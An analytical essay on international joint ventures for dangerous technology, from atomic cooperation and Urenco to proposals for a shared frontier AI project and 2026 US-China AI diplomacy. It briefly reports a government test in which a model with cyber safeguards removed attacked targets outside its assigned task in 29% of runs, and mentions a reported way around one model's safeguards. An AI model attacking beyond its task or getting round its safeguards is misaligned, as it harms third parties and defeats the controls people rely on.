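Britain still had uranium ore that the United States needed. From July 1946 the two countries divided newly available ore equally, but the British could not use all of theirs, while the American programme was running short. Arneson writes that the Americans reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get more ore. Under the arrangement of 7 January 1948, the United States received most of the ore, and Britain got information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its veto over the use of the bomb.

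In 1951, Congress began to loosen the Act with *Public Law 235*, which allowed the United States to share some restricted data with other nations under certain conditions. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in October 1952, but in April 1954 the two countries still had no agreement to exchange information on the design of atomic weapons. They signed one in 1958, after Britain had also tested thermonuclear weapons. By then Britain had knowledge to trade, and the United States could no longer keep it from becoming a nuclear power by refusing to help.

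### A European army with no national armies

In October 1950, four months after the Korean War began, the French prime minister René Pleven proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. The United States wanted West Germany to rearm against the Soviet Union, but France wanted to avoid an independent German army. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* in May 1952.

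The treaty would have barred its members from keeping national armed forces, except those for overseas territories, international missions, policing and guarding the head of state. Members would have supplied soldiers to a common force with one uniform and one budget. Each basic unit would have come from a single country, but army corps would normally have combined units from several countries.

Nine commissioners, no more than two from any country, would have run the community without taking instructions from governments. A council of ministers would have supervised them. France or any other member could have blocked the council's general directives, the promotion of senior officers, and changes to the size of the forces.

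Ordinary council decisions needed a majority of the six governments. If they split three against three, their contributions of money and troops could decide the matter. The treaty at first gave France, West Germany and Italy 3 points each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A side needed at least 9 of the 14 points to win a tie, so only the three large countries voting together could win one.

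In a war, NATO's Supreme Commander in Europe, rather than the ministers, would have had full command of most of the troops. Even in peacetime, the forces would have been at his disposal once they were ready. The Supreme Commander has always been an American, so the United States would have supplied the commander without being a member of the community.

Companies and governments would also have needed the community's licence to make arms, including atomic weapons, and its court could have fined violators up to fifty times the value of the goods. Making the most sensitive weapons in "strategically exposed areas", in practice mainly West Germany, would have required a unanimous vote. France could therefore have vetoed a German bomb, though it would have needed a licence to make its own. ALCIDE (2025), a project that proposes reviving the treaty, nevertheless counts nuclear weapons among the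 issues it leaves unaddressed. The licensing rules would have controlled who made nuclear weapons but would not have created a joint nuclear force.

### France's vote against its own plan

On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to postpone discussion of the treaty, which ended the plan. Every other member except Italy had ratified it, and Italy was ready to, according to CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty*. Communists and supporters of General de Gaulle objected to the loss of sovereignty and to Britain's absence. American pressure to ratify irritated many other deputies, and defeats in Indochina made them reluctant to weaken the French army further.

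The danger that had inspired the plan had also receded. The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol notes that Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended in 1953. He adds that German negotiators had removed the terms that discriminated against their country, such as a ban on a German defence ministry. These changes made the treaty fairer to West Germany but harder for French deputies to accept.

West Germany rearmed anyway, joining NATO in 1955 and getting its own army, which Mourlon-Druol considers much more than it would have gained from the European treaty. By rejecting the treaty, the French deputies kept control of France's forces but gave up most of the control they would have had over Germany's.

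### Missiles that only the Americans could release

The Multilateral Force would have shared nuclear weapons within NATO. By the late 1950s the Soviet Union was developing missiles that could reach the United States. The Wilson Center explains that this made Europeans doubt whether the Americans would risk their own cities to defend them. American officials hoped that a shared force would reassure the allies and remove West Germany's reasons to want its own bomb.

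The plan called for 25 ships that looked like merchant vessels, each with eight Polaris missiles and a crew from several countries. According to Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963), a newspaper report from the time, NATO or a group of its members would own the ships and missiles. It also describes a separate part of the plan, under which Britain and the United States would assign some of their own bombers and submarines to NATO, but each could take them back if it believed its supreme national interests required this. Countries that had helped pay for the ships would have had no such national force to fall back on.

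They could not have fired the missiles without American permission either. *An Analysis of the MLF* concludes that the American veto would remain "absolute" for the foreseeable future. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported in 1964 that West Germany would pay 40% of the cost and that its defence minister spoke openly of persuading the Americans to give up their veto once the force existed. The United States thus wanted to satisfy its allies without giving up control, whereas some German leaders hoped to gain control later.

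Giving every member a veto would also have made it harder to use a weapon when the members needed it. Suppose five governments each had to approve a launch after an attack, and each was 90% likely to agree. If they decided independently, all five would agree only 59% of the time, and an enemy might gamble on a refusal. But vetoes make misuse less likely, and MacAskill and Hadshar use similar arithmetic to argue for shared control of AGI.

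Many military men disliked the plan too. Kustnetsov reports in *The Multilateral Force debates* that its strongest supporters were in the State Department and that Pentagon officials were sceptical. Time magazine quoted Field Marshal Montgomery calling the mixed crews "utter and complete poppycock". The British government responded with its own proposal, the *Atlantic Nuclear Force* (1964), which would have reorganised the alliance's nuclear arrangements.

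President Johnson stopped pressing for the Multilateral Force at the end of 1964. NATO later set up a Nuclear Planning Group in which ministers discuss nuclear policy. The group gave the allies information and some influence without shared ownership of the missiles.

### Urenco and its three governments

In March 1970 Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, agreeing to combine their work on gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines enrich uranium by increasing the share of the type that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use lightly enriched uranium, but similar machines can make material for bombs. The three countries wanted a supply of reactor fuel that did not depend on the United States, which then dominated the western market.

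The Urenco companies sell uranium enrichment to electricity producers. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German energy companies own the rest. A joint committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises the business separately from its board. The committee deals with questions such as secrecy, exports and technology transfer, and each government can veto its decisions. The treaty forbids the joint companies to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, and international inspectors check the nuclear material.

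Urenco resembles Intelsat more than the Baruch Plan. It has customers, revenue and a small group of owners, and it did not stop other countries from enriching uranium. But unlike Intelsat's smaller members, the governments behind Urenco kept a veto over sensitive decisions, and the company handles a technology that is much closer to a weapon than a telephone satellite is.

Urenco later found a way to supply centrifuges without teaching the buyer to make them. Since 2006 it has jointly owned their manufacturer, Enrichment Technology Company, with the French nuclear group now called Orano. A treaty signed at Cardiff in 2005 extended government supervision to this partnership. French and American enrichment plants use the machines as "black boxes". The operators receive working centrifuges but not their design, and the manufacturer's own specialists handle the parts that would reveal it.

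The arrangement lets a customer benefit from the technology without being able to copy it. So far, though, it has been tested only under fairly easy conditions, because France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment knowledge and didn't need to open the machines to become nuclear powers. A customer that badly wanted a bomb would have a stronger reason to open them.

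### The theft of the centrifuge designs

Urenco adopted this practice long after its worst loss. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job at an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Pakistan was not part of the project. But Khan spoke several languages, and in 1974 he helped at the Almelo site to translate secret documents on a German centrifuge.

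India tested a nuclear device in May of that year. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help his country get a bomb. Dutch officials became suspicious and his employer moved him to less sensitive work, but he left for Pakistan in December 1975 and did not return. He had obtained centrifuge designs and learned which European companies supplied the parts. Knowing the suppliers was almost as useful to him as having the designs, because Pakistan could buy parts it did not yet know how to make.

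In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the verdict two years later because the authorities had not served the summons properly. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium in its own plant, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Pakistan might have built a bomb without Khan, since it was also trying to obtain plutonium. Even with the stolen drawings, its engineers needed years to build the machines and learn to run them. But the stolen knowledge probably saved them a great deal of time, and it gave Pakistan a route to the bomb that foreign governments found difficult to block.

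Over the following decades, Khan and a network of dealers supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran's first centrifuges were derived from the designs he had taken from Europe. Libya, which also received weapon plans, gave up its programme in December 2003, two months after western governments intercepted a ship bringing it centrifuge parts. In February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him.

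A leak from a project of three allied governments had therefore helped four countries outside it. Inspectors at Urenco's plants could check that no uranium was missing, but those checks did not protect against an employee copying documents. The later black boxes fixed part of the problem for new customers but could not recover the designs Pakistan already had.

### What AUKUS shares

Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021. Australia cancelled an order for conventionally powered French submarines and chose nuclear-powered ones, which can stay under water much longer. The Australian submarines will carry no nuclear weapons. The United States had previously shared this propulsion technology only with Britain, under their 1958 agreement.

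Under a plan from March 2023, Australia will buy three American Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s and may ask for two more. Britain and Australia will then build a new class from a British design with American technology. Australia will receive the nuclear reactors as complete, sealed units that never need refuelling. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel for the programme. This is similar to Urenco's black boxes, except that the partner receives a warship's whole power source.

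The three countries are also collaborating on undersea drones, cyber technology, AI and other military fields. In 2024 the United States relaxed many of its arms export rules for the two allies, but it still applies them to a list of technologies. Close allies can thus share a great deal while each still decides what to keep back.

Australia has less control over the timing. At least 270 days before transferring a submarine, American law requires the president to certify to Congress that the sale will not weaken the US Navy's undersea capabilities. A 2024 agreement on nuclear propulsion lets any of the three countries leave on a year's notice. The Pentagon reviewed AUKUS in 2025, and the Trump administration decided to continue it. Australia is paying into the American shipbuilding industry years before it is due to receive its first submarine.

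AUKUS is public, unlike the Quebec Agreement, and Congress has passed laws to carry it out. That gives Australia better protection than Britain had in 1946, but a future president could still decide that the US Navy needs the submarines more than Australia does.

### Which projects lasted

The Quebec Agreement helped produce a weapon in less than two years, but the United States ended most of the sharing a year after the war. Urenco has lasted more than half a century. AUKUS is still at an early stage, since no submarine is due to change hands before the 2030s.

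| | Who could end access | Who held the sensitive knowledge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement | The United States, by passing a law | Both countries' scientists, but the United States had the large plants | Congress cut Britain off in 1946 |
| European Defence Community | Each member could block the main decisions | Members, under joint licences | France refused to ratify |
| Multilateral Force | The United States, by refusing to release the missiles | The United States | Never formed |
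| Urenco | Three governments, each with a veto | The partners' companies, later a joint manufacturer | Still operating |
| AUKUS | Any of the three, and the US president before each sale | The United States and Britain | Submarines not yet delivered |

Urenco's partners were more equal than Britain and the United States were in 1946. Each of the three countries had worked on centrifuges before the treaty and had its own plant or knowledge. A partner that left would have damaged the business without leaving the others helpless, and none could cut the others off as easily as Congress cut off Britain. Customers also paid for the product every year, which gave the owners a reason to continue after the political mood of 1970 had passed. The wartime allies had no such business, and they lost their common purpose when Japan surrendered.

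France's 1954 vote suggests that a common enemy is an unreliable basis for a military project that takes years to set up. Pleven made his proposal when war seemed close, but the deputies voted when it seemed less likely. The British and Americans avoided this delay in 1943 by telling almost nobody about their agreement, so it had little legal force once the danger was over.

Urenco is good evidence that a few allies can jointly manage a technology with serious military uses. Two of its founders, Germany and the Netherlands, have never built nuclear weapons, and the three founding governments have kept their vetoes without paralysing the company. But they shared only a way of making fuel, and Britain kept its nuclear weapons outside the project.

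Urenco's record on secrecy is much worse, because A. Q. Khan passed its centrifuge designs to Pakistan. The wartime bomb project also leaked. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and the first Soviet test, in 1949, used a design closely based on the American one. In both cases the partners had agreed who could have the technology, and one person gave it to a government they had excluded. Congress could end information sharing with Britain, and Urenco could stop showing its designs to customers, but neither could take back what Fuchs and Khan had passed on. Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges, whereas someone who stole model weights would already have the finished model.

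## Can a joint venture hold frontier AI?

The table compares Intelsat, CERN, ITER and Airbus with Urenco, whose uranium-enrichment technology is the closest to a weapon.

| | Intelsat | CERN | ITER | Airbus | Urenco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rivals | Soviet Union outside | Soviet bloc outside | United States, Russia and China inside | Boeing outside | American suppliers outside |
| Voting | By expected use, with an American majority until 1973 | One vote for each state | Unanimity in the design stage | Two equal owners at first | Three governments, each with a veto |
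| Exclusivity | Aim of a single system, but no clear ban on others | None | None | None | None for outsiders |
| Military use | Armed forces had their own satellites | None in the laboratory | Peaceful purposes only | Partners made military aircraft separately | No uranium for bombs |
| Secrecy | Members shared inventions from its contracts | Publishes its results | Members share inventions from the project | Ordinary business secrets | Secret designs, which A. Q. Khan took |
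| First proposal to agreement | 1961–1964, about 3 years | 1949–1953, under 4 years | 1985–2006, 21 years | 1967–1969, under 2 years | Late 1960s to 1970, a few years at most |

ITER is the only one of the five that includes the main geopolitical rivals, and it took by far the longest to agree. Urenco is the only one whose main business depends on keeping weapons-related knowledge secret, and its founders were allies. A frontier AI venture between the United States and China would face both difficulties, because its members would be rivals and could not safely publish what they made. A venture among American allies would be closer to Urenco, but China would be outside it with a large programme of its own.

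### Military value

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the top level on its scale for the danger a model poses in cyberattacks. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with such attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models, tried a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an older OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

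These results suggest serious military value, but they don't show that a state with such a model could overpower its rivals. Defenders can use the same skills. Two British government pilot projects used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A nuclear power could probably still retaliate after a severe cyberattack.

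Governments also act on what they expect AI to become. In November 2026 President Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their opponents (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). A leader who believes the winner of the race will dominate has little reason to share, even if the belief is wrong.

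Civilian and military AI are also harder to separate than Intelsat's satellites were from the Pentagon's. Anthropic's Fable 5, which it sold to the public, and Mythos 5, which it gave to a few customers, are the same underlying model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. If a venture shared a version like Fable 5 with its members and kept one like Mythos 5 for a few governments, anyone who got around the safeguards would have most of what the restricted version could do.

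### An American promise to partners

The American government acted on this fear on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said a demonstration of the method had found only minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality.

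The order made no exception for allies. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for "any destination worldwide" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick gave no specific reason, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

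The ban lasted eighteen days. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government first let selected organisations use Mythos, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners.

A joint laboratory in the United States would be especially vulnerable to such an order. If the order covered the laboratory, British and Japanese scientists there would have to stop using a model that their governments had helped pay for. The founders could write an exemption into the treaty, but American officials would be most tempted to override it when they thought a model was dangerous.

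Britain had a similar experience with safety testing. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure. Anthropic then kept Mythos 5.1 from the AI Security Institute, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Americans changed their minds in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). When a reporter asked Narayan whether the new arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

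Both restrictions ended within weeks, so they don't show that the United States would abandon its partners for long. Neither broke a treaty on joint AI development, because none existed. But Britain, one of America's closest allies, had no enforceable right to access and regained it by persuading American officials. A treaty would give partners a stronger claim, although Congress could still override it with a later law, much as the McMahon Act cut off wartime atomic cooperation.

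Partners would be safer if they had some of the computers or the model weights. An ally with its own copy of the weights could keep running a model after the United States cut off access, though it might not get the next one. But each copy would give thieves another target. MacAskill would put half of his project's computing capacity outside the United States. But Global Times reports that Trump said in November he would not allow American companies to build data centres overseas. If he keeps to that, the partners would have to build the data centres and find the chips themselves.

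### Money and time

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, which is roughly what CERN spends in a year. At that rate, they would spend the estimated €25 billion cost of building ITER in about two weeks, and the resources of the European laboratory EFAI in less than a day.

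These comparisons exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the companies also build data centres to serve paying customers, and not all their spending is for AI. A venture could hire one of these companies, as MacAskill proposes, and use the company's existing machines. The governments would then need less money at the start, but they would depend on the company for the staff and equipment they were supposed to oversee.

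The pace of AI progress is harder to accommodate. METR, a research organisation, measures it by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from their first talks with other governments to a signed agreement. At Anthropic's estimated rate, task length would double six times in two years, for example from one hour to 64 hours. Over the three and a half years that CERN needed, it would grow more than a thousandfold.

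The trend may not continue, and METR warns that its present tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. But even much slower progress could make a treaty's terms obsolete before it came into force. A computing threshold for a ban, or a division of votes by each state's strength in AI, could be badly out of date by then. Interim terms like Intelsat's would help.

A national government can move much faster. Anthropic shut down its models the evening the order arrived. If an alarming model appears before a venture exists, the American government will probably deal with it alone, and partners will have to negotiate over a programme it already controls.

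### The exclusivity dilemma

A venture could leave outsiders free to develop frontier AI, just as Airbus leaves Boeing free to build airliners. Its members would then worry that a rival was catching up whenever they delayed a model to make it safer. American officials already worry about this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

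Alternatively, the members could forbid everyone else to develop frontier AI. They would then need inspections and penalties that worked even against the United States and China, which would recreate much of the Baruch Plan. A ban that bound only members would be easier to agree on, but it would restrain cooperative states and leave the others free to race.

MacAskill hopes to persuade outsiders to abstain by offering them shares in the project and trade in AI products. Recent dealings over chips suggest the offer would have to be generous. The United States lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Bessent says China has ordered few while it develops its own. The comparison is imperfect, because Washington was offering older technology and could cancel the licences. But after the June ban, states offered trade in AI would also fear losing access. Members would still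 need inspectors to check that states receiving the benefits were abstaining.

Others rely on a lead large enough to allow caution. Suppose a venture is twelve months ahead and spends four extra months on safety before each new model. If its rival keeps working at the same pace, three such delays use up the lead. Theft of the weights could end it at once. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. Both could be right, since a country can make competitive models with fewer or older chips.

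The United States could try to widen its lead by tightening controls on chips. In mid-November it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and Trump has acknowledged that China will make its own chips if America refuses to sell them. Restrictions may allow more time for caution, but they also give China a stronger reason to stop relying on American chips. The United States might also use the extra time to build more powerful AI instead of making it safer, unless the venture's rules prevented this.

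Governments could also keep the venture and the ban in separate agreements. Andrea Miotti, who helped write the 2023 proposal for the MAGIC monopoly, argued for a ban in a 2026 essay for Persuasion that does not mention a joint laboratory. He wants states to prohibit superintelligence under a treaty with verification, and to use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any state that tries to build it.

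Miotti argues that monitoring is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines to make them. Large data centres also use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti warns that better methods and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

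Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or to reliable records from the chips. Miotti also says no country has an interest in building something that could overpower every government, which may be true but will not persuade a leader who expects to control the result. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA).

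If separate agreements covered inspections and the joint venture, China could accept inspections without joining an American-led venture, and the United States could accept them without sharing its model weights. The inspections could also continue if the venture broke up.

The two powers might not need an authority above them to punish violations. Under the 1987 missile treaty, either the United States or the Soviet Union could have left and built missiles again if the other cheated. That threat deters cheating only if the other side can discover a violation early enough to respond, but a state that stole model weights could use them much sooner than one that seized an atomic plant could make a bomb.

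### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). International Business Times' *U.S. And China Keep Racing To AI Dominance* (2026) reports that Bessent had said beforehand that he was open to discussing shared risks and expected to cover both open and closed models. After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in whether they call the subject "super intelligence" or "AI".

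Experts told VOA that the channel would probably cover events such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems, or an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two sides would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The US took a step toward company reporting on 9 October, when Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

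Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two countries share good methods for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. They planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

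Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed developing frontier AI together. Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That would leave the race in place, though an incident channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis. The channel would need some trust, but much less than a shared laboratory, because neither side would have to reveal its model weights or give up its own programme.

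American cooperation with friendly countries is also modest. The Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan) has announced an AI Accelerator to fund access to trusted AI, its deployment and technical help across the Indo-Pacific (Republic World's *Quad Leaders Oppose Unilateral Actions, Announce New Maritime Surveillance And Cybersecurity Initiatives*). This would spread AI that companies have already developed. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of leading economies to seek common standards for frontier AI, according to LBC, but these do not require a joint laboratory either. The seven European governments behind EFAI have founded one, though it is small.
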